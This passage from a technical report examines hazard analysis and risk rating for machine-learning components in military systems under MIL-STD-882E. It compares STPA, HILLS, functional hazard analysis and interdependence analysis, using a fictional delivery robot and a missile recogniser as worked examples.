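The test also catches some ordinary software. A flight program with a drag table fitted to wind-tunnel measurements could score a point, which would add some work but do little harm. More seriously, a conventional function can make a learned function's errors worse. The optimiser picks the route with the best estimated result, so it tends to pick one where the estimator filled the gaps too favourably. Miller and Nagy nevertheless write that the optimiser's search algorithms are not machine learning and need "no special attention". Analysts who apply the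 two-part test to each function separately would miss this interaction.

Nagy and Sivapragasam make six recommendations. The first three concern functional hazard analysis, and the last three concern subsystem hazard analysis, which examines the inside of one part of the system.

1. Apply the test to every safety-significant function and record which algorithm it will use. If that is a deep neural network, check that there is enough training data and that developers considered simpler methods.
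2. Check that the function needs machine learning at all. Developers may be able to write conventional code for it, perhaps by dividing the cases into smaller groups.
3. Justify the function's autonomy. Document whether a person or conventional technology could check it. If neither can, document its weaknesses, the origin of its data, and whether outsiders will review the data and the success rate.
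4. Describe the hazards of a learned subsystem in the same kind of table as those of any other subsystem.
5. Examine how corrupted inputs could affect the algorithm, and whether its training prepared it for them.
6. Examine how developers gathered, organised and managed the training data.

The second and third are probably the most valuable because they can lead to a different design. For example, the recipient could carry a coded radio tag, and a conventional lock could hold the package until it detects the tag's signal. A thief might steal the tag, but a passing lookalike would no longer be in danger.

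### Inside the planner's selector

Nagy and Sivapragasam demonstrate subsystem hazard analysis on the selector because its algorithm is simple. For a class *c* and inputs *x₁* to *x₁₇*, a naïve Bayes classifier calculates

P(c) × P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c) × … × P(x₁₇ | c)

P(c) is the share of training examples that belong to class *c*, and P(x₁ | c) is the share of those examples in which the first input has the value *x₁*. The selector picks the class with the highest result.

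Suppose one class describes crowded streets and another describes empty ones, and all the inputs except the pedestrian count favour "crowded" by three to one. If the message with the pedestrian count fails to arrive, the database stores a zero. Zeros are ten times as common among the "empty" examples as among the "crowded" ones, so the odds become ten to three in favour of "empty". The planner then wrongly uses the statistics for empty streets and may send a robot with a dangerous package through a crowd.

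The formula treats the inputs as independent within each class, and Nagy and Sivapragasam advise analysts to ask whether they are. If three inputs all depend on the missing count, the selector multiplies the odds by ten three times. With the other 14 inputs still favouring "crowded" by three to one, the odds become 1,000 to 3 against it, so because of one lost message the selector assigns a probability of more than 99% to the wrong class.

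They also list a setting called alpha, which handles values that never occurred in training. Suppose none of a class's 3,000 training examples includes heavy snow. Without alpha, a report of heavy snow makes the product zero and rules the class out, whatever the other 16 inputs are. If the weather input has four possible values and alpha is 1, the share for snow becomes (0 + 1) / (3,000 + 4), or about 0.03%, so the class remains possible.

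Nagy and Sivapragasam suggest asking six questions about possible corruption of each message, database query and software interface that feeds the selector. Would corruption produce inputs that require extra training? Would the training data have to become more complex? Should developers consider corruption when they choose the algorithm? How many more examples would they need? Can they find or create enough? Would those examples resemble real corruption?

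The remedy in all these questions is to train the selector to tolerate bad data. It may be simpler to have the planner detect a missing message and wait for it before planning. Engineers can verify such a rule by conventional means, so analysts should ask about it first.

Which questions to ask about training data depends on where the data came from. Developers may have taken all the inputs from one source or combined inputs from several. Nagy and Sivapragasam want training inputs to match the inputs the system receives in use. If developers trained the selector on complete records from a single simulation, but the fielded planner combines five feeds, the selector will have to handle late and missing values that were absent from its training data.

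### STPA: unsafe commands and missing feedback

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas in which analysts start from the harm and work back through the people and machines that have control. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, explain its four steps, which for the robots could go as follows:

1. Define losses and hazards. The loss is injury to someone other than the recipient. One hazard is that a robot has its package within reach of bystanders.
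2. Draw a diagram of who or what gives commands, and what information comes back. For example, the timing function commands each robot's speed and receives its position.
3. Identify commands that would be unsafe to give, to leave out, to give at the wrong time, or to continue for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about, for instance because feedback is missing or because the controller has a wrong picture of the situation.

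Suppose the first robot detours to avoid a thief. The timing function slows the second robot so that the two robots still arrive together. The second robot is in a market, where it stands among the shoppers for five minutes with a dangerous package. If a thief approaches it there, it also detours, and the timing function then delays the first robot.

A functional hazard analysis could easily miss this hazard because no function is absent, wrong, early or late. The detour and the slowing both meet their requirements. STPA requires analysts to consider the command "slow down" in different situations, so they are more likely to think of a crowd. They would then ask why the timing function gives the command there. If it receives only positions and arrival times, the missing feedback is information about people nearby. The designers could supply that information, or stop robots from waiting in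 crowded places even if this makes them arrive at different times. The second option brings back the hazard of a late robot, so it would need a rule that the late robot keeps its package locked.

STPA also covers people who take no part in the mission. Rismani and colleagues applied it to three civilian systems: a sepsis warning for premature babies, an automatic insulin pump, and programs that generate images from text. A common finding was a lack of feedback between the teams that made data sets and those that trained models on them. In the robot case, the people who create the synthetic street scenes may never hear which passers-by the recogniser mistook for the recipient.

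Rismani and colleagues also found that an organisation's rules can change who or what has control. If a hospital requires doctors to act on the sepsis warning, the warning system in effect controls the doctors, even though it is officially an aid. The planner would likewise control its operators if they had orders to accept its routes, and analysts would need a second diagram for that case.

The diagrams leave out detail. Analysts would probably draw the planner as a single box and record that it could send a robot along a dangerous route. They would not discover that one lost message can count three times unless they examined the planner's inner workings, as in the subsystem analysis.

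### HILLS: guide words at three levels

Chemical engineers have used hazard and operability studies (HAZOP) for about 50 years. A team divides a plant into parts and combines each part with guide words such as "no", "more" and "less". For a cooling pipe, the team considers "no flow" and asks what could stop the flow and what would happen next. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) adapted the method for systems with learned components, with part of their funding from the British Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Their version, HILLS, adds guide words such as "invalid", "incomplete" and "perturbed", which covers attacks. They tried it on an underwater vehicle that finds its dock with a camera.

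A team could apply the three levels of HILLS to the robots like this:

| Level | Part | Guide word | Possible finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Images sent from the camera to the recogniser | No | The images stop and the robot walks on without seeing |
| Learning lifecycle | Labels on the training images | Wrong | Someone labelled a lookalike as the recipient |
| Inside the model | Layers that extract features from the image | Wrong | The network loses details that distinguish the recipient |

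Qi and colleagues call findings at the lower two levels "latent hazards" because they cannot lead directly to a mishap. Under MIL-STD-882E, these findings are causal factors.

The last row could arise from pooling layers, which shrink an image by merging neighbouring values. If a distant face is 16 pixels wide and the network halves the image's width three times, the face is then only two values wide in each of the network's internal images. If the earlier layers have not picked out the shape of the nose and chin, the later ones cannot recover it, and the robot may approach a lookalike. An STPA diagram would normally show the recogniser as one box, so analysts might record that it can confuse two people without finding this cause.

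The remedies at this level are often vague. Qi and colleagues suggest "using deeper layers" when the underwater vehicle's network has too few, and choosing "an appropriate pooling type" when a pooling layer has unsuitable settings. They assume that remedies at higher levels are easier, and let the team stop before the inner level if those remedies deal with every hazard. This would often be sensible for the robots. For example, requiring a robot to be within 20 metres before it identifies anyone could avoid the pooling problem without anyone having to interpret the layers.

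Connecting findings at different levels is also hard. Qi and colleagues suggest looking for matching guide words. For instance, "no action" by the vehicle may be related to "no localisation" in its software. They acknowledge that this works only when the experts happen to choose the same words. They also sketch a network of conditional probabilities, but its numbers are illustrative, and experts would have to supply real ones.

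### Interdependence analysis of people and robots

Nagy and Miller used interdependence analysis to examine how people and learned functions support each other. Analysts divide the mission into tasks, and the tasks into the abilities they require. For each ability, they name a performer and a possible helper, and rate the performer from green for capable to red for incapable. Nagy and Miller admit that these ratings are subjective. The analysts then ask whether the human can observe what the machine is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it to do something else.

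In the test case, all three depend on the operator's screen. It has seven functions that let a person intervene: take manual control, change who receives the package, cancel a delivery, check the recipient by eye, abort, change the required probability of success, and replace a learned method of recognition or navigation with a conventional one. For recognition, Nagy and Miller rely on a human to check the person the robot sees, which they note may be impossible in other systems.

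Two of their rows together point to a hazard. In one, a user checks the recipient's identity, and in the other, the robots time their deliveries to coincide. A user who supervises both robots may therefore have two people to check at once. If each check takes eight seconds and each robot hands over its package after ten, the user finishes the second check after 16 seconds, six seconds too late. A functional hazard analysis that lists "check the recipient" once would probably miss this, because the user has enough time for either robot alone.

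One weakness of the table is that it names the evaluator as the human helper for the selector and the estimator. The evaluator is a safety reviewer, who would not normally be present during a mission. A real programme would need to name an operator and show that person useful information. Nagy and Miller suggest that the screen should show where and how the estimator has filled a gap. Otherwise, they argue, the user's authority to approve a route is meaningless.

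They are more optimistic about user errors, which they think proper training can address. But training had taught the Patriot crew in the Tornado shootdown to trust their system. The analysis is also partly meant to justify a lower criticality rating by adding human checks, which gives a programme a reason to overrate how well people will perform them.

Nagy and Miller write that their method does not completely solve the problem of evaluating learned components in weapons. They recommend adding a column for suspected root causes and suggest that NOSSA consider requiring the analysis before it certifies a system.

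### Do hazards come from components or interactions?

Followers of Leveson object to examining a system one component at a time. Leveson writes in the *STPA Handbook* that accidents can result from unsafe interactions between components even when none of them has failed. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applies her work to learned systems. One lesson he draws is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

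Dobbe gives the example of a driver who died in Florida in 2016 when his Tesla, with Autopilot on, hit a lorry crossing the road. Investigators found that the car's automation was not designed to identify a crossing lorry and could not do so. They also found that the design allowed drivers to stop paying attention for long periods. Testing the automation against its own design would therefore not have revealed the danger, which came from combining it with an inattentive driver on a road that lorries could cross. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) extends the argument to benchmark scores and robustness tests, which measure properties of a component.

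Conversely, analysts who concentrate on the whole system may overlook faults inside the learned component. Devoid and Middendorf, in *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems*, argue that sources of hazards that nobody addresses at the component level "will be missed at the software safety level". Their employer, an American safety consultancy, uses four analyses, which cover the data, the model, the operating conditions, and the component's place in the larger system. The mislabelled lookalike supports their view because a diagram of commands and feedback during the mission would not reveal it.

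In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue that existing safety processes still apply to autonomous systems, but that engineers must supplement them, especially where learned components handle perception and decisions.

This seems right, and the Navy finding is compatible with it. Nagy and Sivapragasam claim only that functional hazard analysis can identify which functions matter for safety. In the market example, the analysis would still class the timing function as safety-significant, since a late robot could deliver to the wrong person. But it would probably not identify the situation in which a correct command becomes dangerous, which designers need to know to choose a control measure. The evidence for the finding is also weak, because it comes from one fictional system, and the people who analysed it had decided in advance which mishap mattered. Analysts of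 a real weapon would have to think of the mishaps themselves.

Leveson's school also overstates its case. *STPA Primer* says that STPA identifies a superset of the causes that other techniques identify. Analysts could include the lost message and the pooling layer in an STPA of the robots, but the four steps do not require that much detail.

A team with limited time could begin with a functional hazard analysis to find the functions that matter. It could then use STPA wherever several functions or people control the same robot, and look inside the learned components whose errors no other part of the system would stop.

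### Evidence comparing the methods

STPA has done well in comparisons on conventional systems. Analysts applied it to the warning system of a US Army helicopter, the UH-60MU, and compared the results with an independent analysis that followed MIL-STD-882E and a civil aviation standard. Using STPA, they found all the causes listed in the other analysis, as well as design flaws and human behaviour missing from it. The functional hazard analysis included people only where they were assumed to correct a failure. In a separate comparison on a system that prevents aircraft collisions, STPA was more complete than a fault tree. Supporters of STPA did much of this work, and neither system depended on machine learning.

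Defence programmes have used such methods on larger systems. *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) analysed the US Ballistic Missile Defense System, which combines parts that different programmes developed independently. Hazards that arise between such parts are easy to miss because no single programme is responsible for them. *A Structured and Comprehensive Air Vehicle Risk Assessment* (2022) describes how the manufacturer Bell combined STPA with MIL-STD-882E and civil standards on an Army helicopter programme. The paper reports that the combination identified hazards more completely, but this is Bell's account of its own approach.

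Most of the evidence on learned systems shows only that analysts can carry out a method. Crombie (2025) presented an STPA of a language-processing system in which 25 loss scenarios came from inadequate feedback and 19 from a controller's incorrect model of the process. Another 86 did not involve an unsafe command; in some of these, a correct command was not carried out properly. The analysis led to more than 100 proposed control measures. These numbers do not show how many hazards another method would have found, or how many of the scenarios were serious. Qi and colleagues consider HAZOP easier to carry out and explain than STPA, but they cite earlier literature for this and did not apply both methods to their underwater vehicle.

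The robot case would suit a fair comparison of methods because it is unclassified. Organisers could plant 20 known hazards in the design, give separate teams the same time and documents but different methods, and count how many each team found. They should use several teams for each method, since differences in skill could easily outweigh differences between methods.

### Language models as assistants

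These methods take a lot of expert time, and researchers have begun to use language models for some of the work. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help analyze an app that recommends hiking trails. They identified 145 losses for 20 groups of people, and then 1,159 hazards, which took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. They merged the hazards into 50 with the model's help and human supervision.

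Some of the 50 hazards would matter to a safety engineer, such as the app recommending a trail in dangerous conditions. Others are missing control measures, such as the lack of a central dashboard. Hong and colleagues explored controls for only three, and they stress that developers still have to judge what is relevant. Their work is a position paper with one example, so the large number of hazards is weak evidence that the list was complete.

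In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a free tool in which language models carry out parts of an STPA. They report high accuracy on real STPA models made by engineers and researchers. If those STPA models served as the correct answers, the accuracy figure measures agreement with the earlier analysts, who may have missed hazards. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that language models can help more when the analysis consists of small, well-defined tasks with a record of how each result follows from the last. The same argument applies to other systematic methods, so it is not a reason to prefer STPA.

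Automation bias is a danger here too, because an analyst who starts from 50 tidy entries may not look for more. It would be safer for the team to write its own list first, then ask the model for additions and check each one against the design. For the robots, a model could describe hundreds of street scenes in which the timing function outputs "slow down". Few people would have the patience to write that many, but the team could read them and pick out the market scene.

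## Rating the risk of a learned function

After analysts find a hazard, they rate it to determine how much safety work the software needs and what risk somebody must formally accept before the weapon enters service. MIL-STD-882E has one scale for the hazards of a whole system and another for its software. Both scales cause problems when the software is a trained network.

### Severity and probability

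The Department of Defense sorts mishaps into four severity categories. A catastrophic mishap could kill or totally disable someone, or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could cause permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. Marginal mishaps cause someone to miss at least a day of work, and negligible ones do less harm than that.

The top severity category begins at a single death, so an accident that kills one sailor is rated as severe as a missile strike on a full hospital. A smaller warhead might save dozens of lives without changing the category. Since nearly every weapon can kill somebody by mistake, the risk rating usually depends on probability.

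| Probability level | Example range | Risk if the mishap is catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High |
| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious |
| Improbable | Less than 1 in a million | Medium |
| Eliminated | Cannot happen | None |

A programme may use other ranges if it documents them. It must also choose what to count, such as firings, flight hours or the life of one item, and this choice can change the rating. Suppose a hospital tower comes into the missile's view on 1% of firings, the recogniser labels 2% of such towers "launcher", and the crew and other safeguards fail to stop 35% of the resulting attacks. The probability of a mishap is

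0.01 × 0.02 × 0.35 = 0.00007 per firing

The probability of a hospital strike is 0.00007 per firing, which is Remote, so the risk is Serious. If the recogniser processes 100 images in each flight, the probability per image is 0.0000007, which is Improbable, and the risk drops to Medium although the missile is the same. Firings are the better unit because people could die in each one. Over 10,000 firings, the expected number of hospital strikes is 0.7.

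### How much control the software has

The Department does not let programmes rate software by severity and probability alone. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks from records of thousands of similar valves, but most software is written for one application, and the Department holds that its probability of failure "cannot be based on historical data". The standard therefore combines severity with the software control category to give a software criticality index. The index sets the level of rigor, which is the minimum set of analyses and tests. For a function that could contribute to a catastrophic mishap, the matrix gives these values:

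| Control category | Criticality index | Required work | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing | A seeker that nobody can stop in time |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | The same | A seeker that an independent safeguard can stop in time |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | The same without analysis of code | An armed vehicle that needs an operator's command to fire and has independent safeguards |
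| 4. Influential | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing | A decision aid, on a loose reading |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | None | A program that sorts invoices |

An abort link alone does not move a seeker out of category 1. In the earlier example, the crew's command reached the missile two seconds after impact, so they could not intervene. To reach category 3, an armed vehicle must have redundant, independent safeguards for each hazardous condition, and they must work in the time available. A "fire" button alone is not enough. If the operator sees only the recogniser's label on the recogniser's own image, automation bias makes the button a weak safeguard, and category 2 is more accurate.

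The decision aid is the hardest to categorise. Category 4 covers advisory software that produces information of a "safety-related nature", and the Department defines "safety-related" as involving only marginal or negligible mishaps. Advice on which building to attack is safety-critical, so it falls outside category 4. Software that produces safety-critical information belongs in category 3, provided the system has several independent safeguards. An aid that tells a ship's crew to fire at once, where a delay would let a missile through, fits category 2. A slower planner with no independent check on its advice fits none of the definitions exactly, and the cautious choice is to treat it as category 2 until the programme adds such a check.

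### Why code analysis says little about a trained network

The usual code-level test for the most critical software is modified condition/decision coverage. For a fuze that arms only if the missile has accelerated, flown a set distance and received no abort command, engineers must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This takes as few as four tests, from which they learn a good deal about when the fuze will arm.

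A recogniser's program mostly multiplies and adds, with a few simple comparisons, such as those used to replace negative numbers with zero. A handful of images could therefore exercise every branch and give perfect coverage. Coverage would probably be just as good with random numbers in place of all the trained parameters, although the recogniser could then no longer tell a launcher from a hospital.

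Nagy and Sivapragasam therefore advise programmes to reduce the authority of learned functions, aiming for category 3 wherever a mishap could be catastrophic. This changes the index from 1 to 2, which removes the requirement to analyse code but not design. Analysing the design raises the same difficulty. One question their project set out to answer was what analysis of architecture, design or code means when even the developers have a limited understanding of the network.

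The advice is still good when the change actually reduces the risk. A written rule that locks a vehicle's gun outside a fixed area is ordinary software, so engineers can analyse its code, and it works whatever the recogniser outputs. But a programme might add a confirmation button, claim category 3 and do less work on a vehicle that is no safer.

A programme can also leave the work for index 1 undone. It must then record the software's contribution to risk as High, and the programme manager must either pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of a High risk. Recording the High risk is more honest than inflating the control category. But no amount of money will make code analysis informative for a learned seeker, and officials who see "High" on every learned function may begin to sign acceptances without much thought.

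An optional appendix to the standard more usefully rates a software defect by how many independent interlocks or human actions would still prevent a catastrophic mishap. The defect's contribution to risk is High if none remain, Serious if one does, Medium if two do and Low if three do. An analyst can apply this to the missile without understanding the network, by assuming that the recogniser has labelled the hospital a "launcher" and counting the remaining safeguards. A limit on the search area counts only if it excludes the hospital. Two officers who look at the same picture should count as one safeguard, since whatever misleads one will probably mislead the other.

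### The fourteen tasks proposed for the Navy

The existing tasks suit learned functions poorly, so NOSSA funded research into new ones. *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems* (Nagy, 2022) lists fourteen tasks that came out of work on the package-delivery test case. The first three repeat Nagy's earlier recommendations with Sivapragasam.

| Task | What the team does | Stages |
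|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check whether the function relies on approximated or sampled data | Requirements |
| 2 | Justify using a learned function instead of ordinary code | Requirements |
| 3 | Justify the function's degree of autonomy | Requirements |
| 4 | Discuss good development practice, including whether a human could reduce the autonomy | Requirements, architecture, testing |
| 5 | Rank the inputs that should matter most for each category | Requirements, architecture, coding |
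| 6 | Group those inputs by importance and by availability during a mission | Requirements, architecture, coding |
| 7 | Discuss whether the training data is good enough and large enough | Requirements, architecture, coding |
| 8 | Set aside random test data before any developer uses it | Requirements, testing |
| 9 | Tabulate expected and actual performance with missing or sparse data | Requirements, design, testing |
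| 10 | Count how often the function confuses each category with each other one | Design, testing |
| 11 | Measure how well it separates categories across all thresholds | Design, coding, testing |
| 12 | Balance underfitting against overfitting | Design |
| 13 | Complete a subsystem hazard analysis in a set format | Design, coding, testing |
| 14 | Discuss good practice for the algorithm | Design, coding, testing |

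Tasks 5 and 6 would help with the robots' planner. Experts might rank the pedestrian count as the most important input for recognising a crowded street. If that count often fails to arrive during a mission, the team has found a weakness before anyone trains the planner. Task 9 would then require figures for the planner's performance without the count.

Task 11 needs more care because its usual result summarises every possible threshold, and a missile uses only one. That result is the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms as the threshold varies. The area is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. A recogniser with a slightly larger area could still make more wrong attacks at the threshold the missile uses.

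In the scheme Green describes, a team chooses one of five levels of confidence, and that level determines which tasks it carries out. The top level uses all fourteen tasks at every stage where they apply, and the next omits the coding stage. The lowest lists only tasks 1 to 4 during requirements. These tasks consist of classification, justification and discussion, whereas even conventional software with a criticality index of 4 needs safety testing. Reviewers should therefore tie the levels to severity and control. Otherwise a programme could choose the lowest level for a seeker.

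Most of the tasks produce a document or a discussion instead of a pass or a fail, and no published result shows that teams who follow them build safer components. None explicitly tests whether a model relies on background clues, such as concrete under a launcher. Nagy's accompanying paper treats adversarial attack as outside system safety, though it would have developers analyse the vulnerability where attack is a concern. Even so, the tasks raise the question of whether to use a learned function at the start of a project, when the decision is easier to change. Nagy proposes putting the first nine tasks in an AI Development Plan that the contract requires the supplier to deliver. Only the standard's definitions and general requirements bind a contractor automatically, so the government has to name any further task in the contract.

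### What failure-free tests can prove

If analysis of the network reveals little, a programme has to lean on testing. Suppose a component fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the 95% upper bound on *p*, take the largest value at which a clean record would still have a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

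n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0

When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. A programme needs about three million trials without a failure to show that a catastrophic mishap is Improbable, which requires an upper bound of one in a million. One failure in those trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 in a million.

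Firing three million missiles is impractical. A simulator running ten flights a second could complete that many in three and a half days, but the resulting bound would apply only to the simulated missile in simulated conditions. The bound also depends on assumptions that are hard to meet in testing and even harder to meet in war.

- *The trials are independent.* Three million images from 1,000 flights are not three million trials, because neighbouring images are nearly identical. If each flight counts as one trial, the bound is 0.3%. In war, an enemy who finds a trick that works will repeat it, so one failure makes others more likely.
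- *The trials resemble use.* The bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the tests. If 1% of the three million trials involved deception, the bound for deception alone is one in 10,000, and an enemy may use a kind of deception that was in none of them.
- *Observers notice every failure.* If they notice only half, the bound doubles. A force often cannot inspect what its missiles hit.
- *The component stays the same.* Retraining changes its outputs, so earlier trials no longer count in full.

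A second safeguard can reduce the number of trials needed. If a recogniser and an independent check each fail no more than once in 1,000 trials, both fail together no more than once in a million. Supporting each individual rate at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, though confidence in the combined rate is somewhat lower. But if dust impairs both, so that the check also fails in one in ten of the recogniser's failures, the combined rate rises to one in 10,000, a hundred times worse. Programmes should therefore test the safeguards together in bad conditions as well as separately.

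### Why peace and war need separate ratings

A single average can hide the period when a weapon is most dangerous. Suppose the probability of a mishap is 0.000001 per hour in peacetime and 0.001 in conflict, and 5% of the hours are conflict:

0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00005

The average mishap rate is about twenty times too low for conflict and about fifty times too high for peacetime. In 1,000 hours of conflict the force should expect one mishap, but a planner who used the average would expect 0.05. About 98% of all mishaps would occur in the 5% of hours that are conflict, so a long safe record in peacetime is evidence only about the conditions in which the other 2% occur.

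In the standard's example ranges, the average is Remote, which makes a catastrophic risk Serious, while the conflict figure is Occasional, which makes the same risk High. Someone who relied on the average would therefore have accepted a risk as Serious that is High in wartime. The 5% share of conflict hours is also a guess about politics, and it may rise to nearly 100% once a long war begins.

The standard allows separate ratings. Analysts rate a hazard "at a given point in time" and across all the system's modes, and one system may need several risk acceptances for different events. But the Department's examples of modes are maintenance, test, operation, storage, transport and disposal, and its examples of events are mainly tests, demonstrations and fielding. A programme that wants a wartime rating therefore has to define one itself.

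Army safety staff are moving toward a similar approach. Mutuel's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* describes work at the Army's Aviation and Missile Command to combine equipment risk with operational risk, which the Army has handled separately. The command that receives a learned system would also monitor it. The office is adapting the criteria for severity, control authority and level of rigor in its software safety regulation.

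A wartime figure will be mostly guesswork, since few programmes can test against a real enemy, but the average contains the same guess and hides it. Analysts can give a range, and if it runs from Serious to High, they should rate the hazard High. A bigger problem is that there could be so many ratings that nobody reads them. A separate rating is probably worth having only where a condition changes the probability by a factor of ten or more, as jamming, deception or a new region might.

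Even separate ratings can miss a large change in probability, because the upper limit of the Remote level is 1,000 times the lower limit. If conflict raised a hazard's probability from two in a million to nine in 10,000, the hazard would be 450 times as likely but still rated Remote. The record should therefore give the probability as well as the level.

### The unfinished revision of the standard

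MIL-STD-882F, the Air Force's draft successor of January 2021, would have dealt with some of these problems. According to Green, its covering letter said that software hazard analysis had long assumed deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input. The draft defined some safety tasks for contractors and was to include an AI criticality matrix and index, but both were unfinished.

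In February 2021 defence standards officials decided to set up a joint working group, which had to consider whether to replace the military standard. American law requires federal agencies to use non-government standards where this is lawful and practical. Hales reports that the group identified 31 candidates and found only one, the industry standard GEIA-STD-0010, worth a full evaluation. The group rejected it in December 2022, partly because the standard had no mandatory risk matrix and its wording was not contractually binding.

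The September 2023 change dealt with civilian harm, and Hales lists nothing about AI in it. The search for gaps in the existing standard began in May 2023 and was meant to take two or three months. In October 2024, DeLuca and Vega reported the 62 gaps, and officials could still revise the standard, cancel it or adopt another. If they chose to revise it, the Air Force would publish 882F in increments and then plan an 882G. Mutuel's plan lists AI among the subjects for 882F.

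No successor to MIL-STD-882E appears to have come into force by October 2026. USD(R&E)'s *System Safety Engineering*, a page from the Pentagon's research and engineering office, still named 882E as the standard in November 2025, and *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) treats it as the standard that military vehicle makers must meet. EverySpec's *MIL-STD-882 Rev. E* (2012) listed it as active in March 2026. In September 2026, the latest entry in the document history on GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (1996) was the change of 27 September 2023. Commercial catalogues can be out of date, so a programme should check the Pentagon's own database before it signs a contract.

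Programmes could add wartime ratings and tasks for learned functions without waiting for 882F, because the current standard allows other definitions and matrices with formal approval. Under its guidance, a modified software matrix should require at least as much work as the original.

### Should the comparison be with people and older weapons?

Some would say that all these ratings use the wrong test, because a force that rejects a recogniser will still attack launchers, using tired crews or less accurate weapons that also kill civilians. If the recogniser makes fewer mistakes than they do, rejecting it because nobody can prove an error rate of one in a million would lead to more deaths.

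This is a serious argument, and it makes the evidence easier to obtain. If trained crews attack the wrong object in 1% of their decisions, about 300 independent trials without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the recogniser does no worse. The standard also allows the comparison, because it defines acceptable risk as whatever the responsible authority is willing to accept without further measures, and that authority can reasonably consider what would happen without the recogniser.

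For a fair comparison, people and the learned function should be tested on the same cases in the same conditions, and the people should have the information and training they would normally have. In the Air Force planning trial where only 48% of human plans were valid, the operators were working outside their normal training. The human error rate is also uncertain, since two errors in 100 decisions are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 7%. For a decision aid, the comparison should be between people with the aid and people without it.

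A recogniser with a lower error rate can also cause more wrong attacks if it increases the number of attacks. If crews attack 100 targets a day and are wrong 1% of the time, they make one wrong attack a day. If a recogniser is wrong 0.5% of the time but lets the force attack 1,000 targets a day, the result is five wrong attacks a day. The faster campaign might end the war sooner, as a commander may argue, but a hazard analysis cannot test that strategic claim.

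Copies of the same software are also more likely than people to make the same mistake at once. One hundred crews have different habits and will seldom all make the same mistake on the same morning, but one hundred missiles with the same recogniser may do so when the enemy tries a new decoy. Even if the crews and the missiles have the same average error rate, the missiles' worst day can therefore be much worse.

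A favourable comparison is therefore a good reason to field a weapon that still carries a Serious or High risk, but not to skip the rating or leave out a control. The Department's stated goal is to reduce each risk to the lowest acceptable level that cost, schedule and performance allow, so a recogniser that makes half as many mistakes as a crew should still have an abort command if those limits allow one. The comparison should also count soldiers and civilians separately, because an armed vehicle with nobody aboard might reduce total deaths while increasing civilian deaths.

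## What the hazard list should contain

The hazard list, which British engineers call a hazard log, records each hazard that analysts have found and rated. Other people need to be able to use it for years, because a missile may stay in service long after its designers have changed jobs. An entry for a learned component needs more detail than one for a valve, because the component's behaviour can change with the next update and depends on data that few readers will see.

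### The fields of an entry

Thirteen fields cover what a later reader needs to know.

1. The *system hazard* comes first, in one sentence, because an entry that names only a data fault may close too early.
2. Analysts need the *possible mishap* to rate severity.
3. The *people at risk* may be the crew, other friendly forces or civilians. The severity categories do not distinguish between them, and a control measure can protect one group by endangering another.
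4. The *operating conditions* are those in which the entry holds. Tests in clear air support no conclusion about dust.
5. The *causal factors* should each have a named owner who can repair them. Otherwise the data scientists may never hear of a fault in their data.
6. The *model and data version* identifies the component that the analysts examined, including its training data, test data, sensor and engagement threshold.
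7. *How the error would be noticed* covers monitors and people, with the errors they are likely to miss. A blank here means that recovery depends on luck.
8. The *safe state* needs a note of whom it could hurt.
9. The *control measures* should be marked as working or planned, because a planned abort link protects nobody.
10. The *evidence* consists of test results with sample sizes, failures included.
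11. The *remaining risk* is the rating with the controls in place. It should include the estimated probability, since one probability level can span a factor of 1,000.
12. *Who accepted the risk* is a named official, with a date and an expiry date.
13. *What reopens the entry* is a list of events after which nobody should rely on it until someone has reviewed it.

### An entry for the missile's recogniser

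The entry below applies these fields to the missile and hospital tower used throughout. All its figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System hazard | The missile is armed and in flight, the recogniser has output "launcher" for a hospital tower, and nothing else will stop the attack |
| Possible mishap | The missile hits the hospital (catastrophic) |
| People at risk | Patients, staff, visitors and people in nearby buildings |
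| Operating conditions | Daylight, clear air, no snow, dive angles of 30° to 50°, one named region |
| Causal factors | Few training images of towers with helicopter pads (data team); use of concrete as a clue (model team); ice on the camera window (airframe team); damaged model file (ship's weapons officer) |
| Model and data version | Recogniser 3.2, training set 7, test set 4, camera model B, engagement threshold 0.99 |
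| How the error would be noticed | The unfamiliar-input monitor alerts the crew, who look at the picture. A tower that resembles the training images of launchers may raise no alarm |
| Safe state | Before the dive, fly to an empty area that the crew chose before launch. After it begins, disarm the warhead; wreckage may still hit the building |
| Control measures | Working: search area that excludes mapped hospitals, target selection at least 6 km away, abort command, window heater, file check. Planned: more images of helicopter pads |
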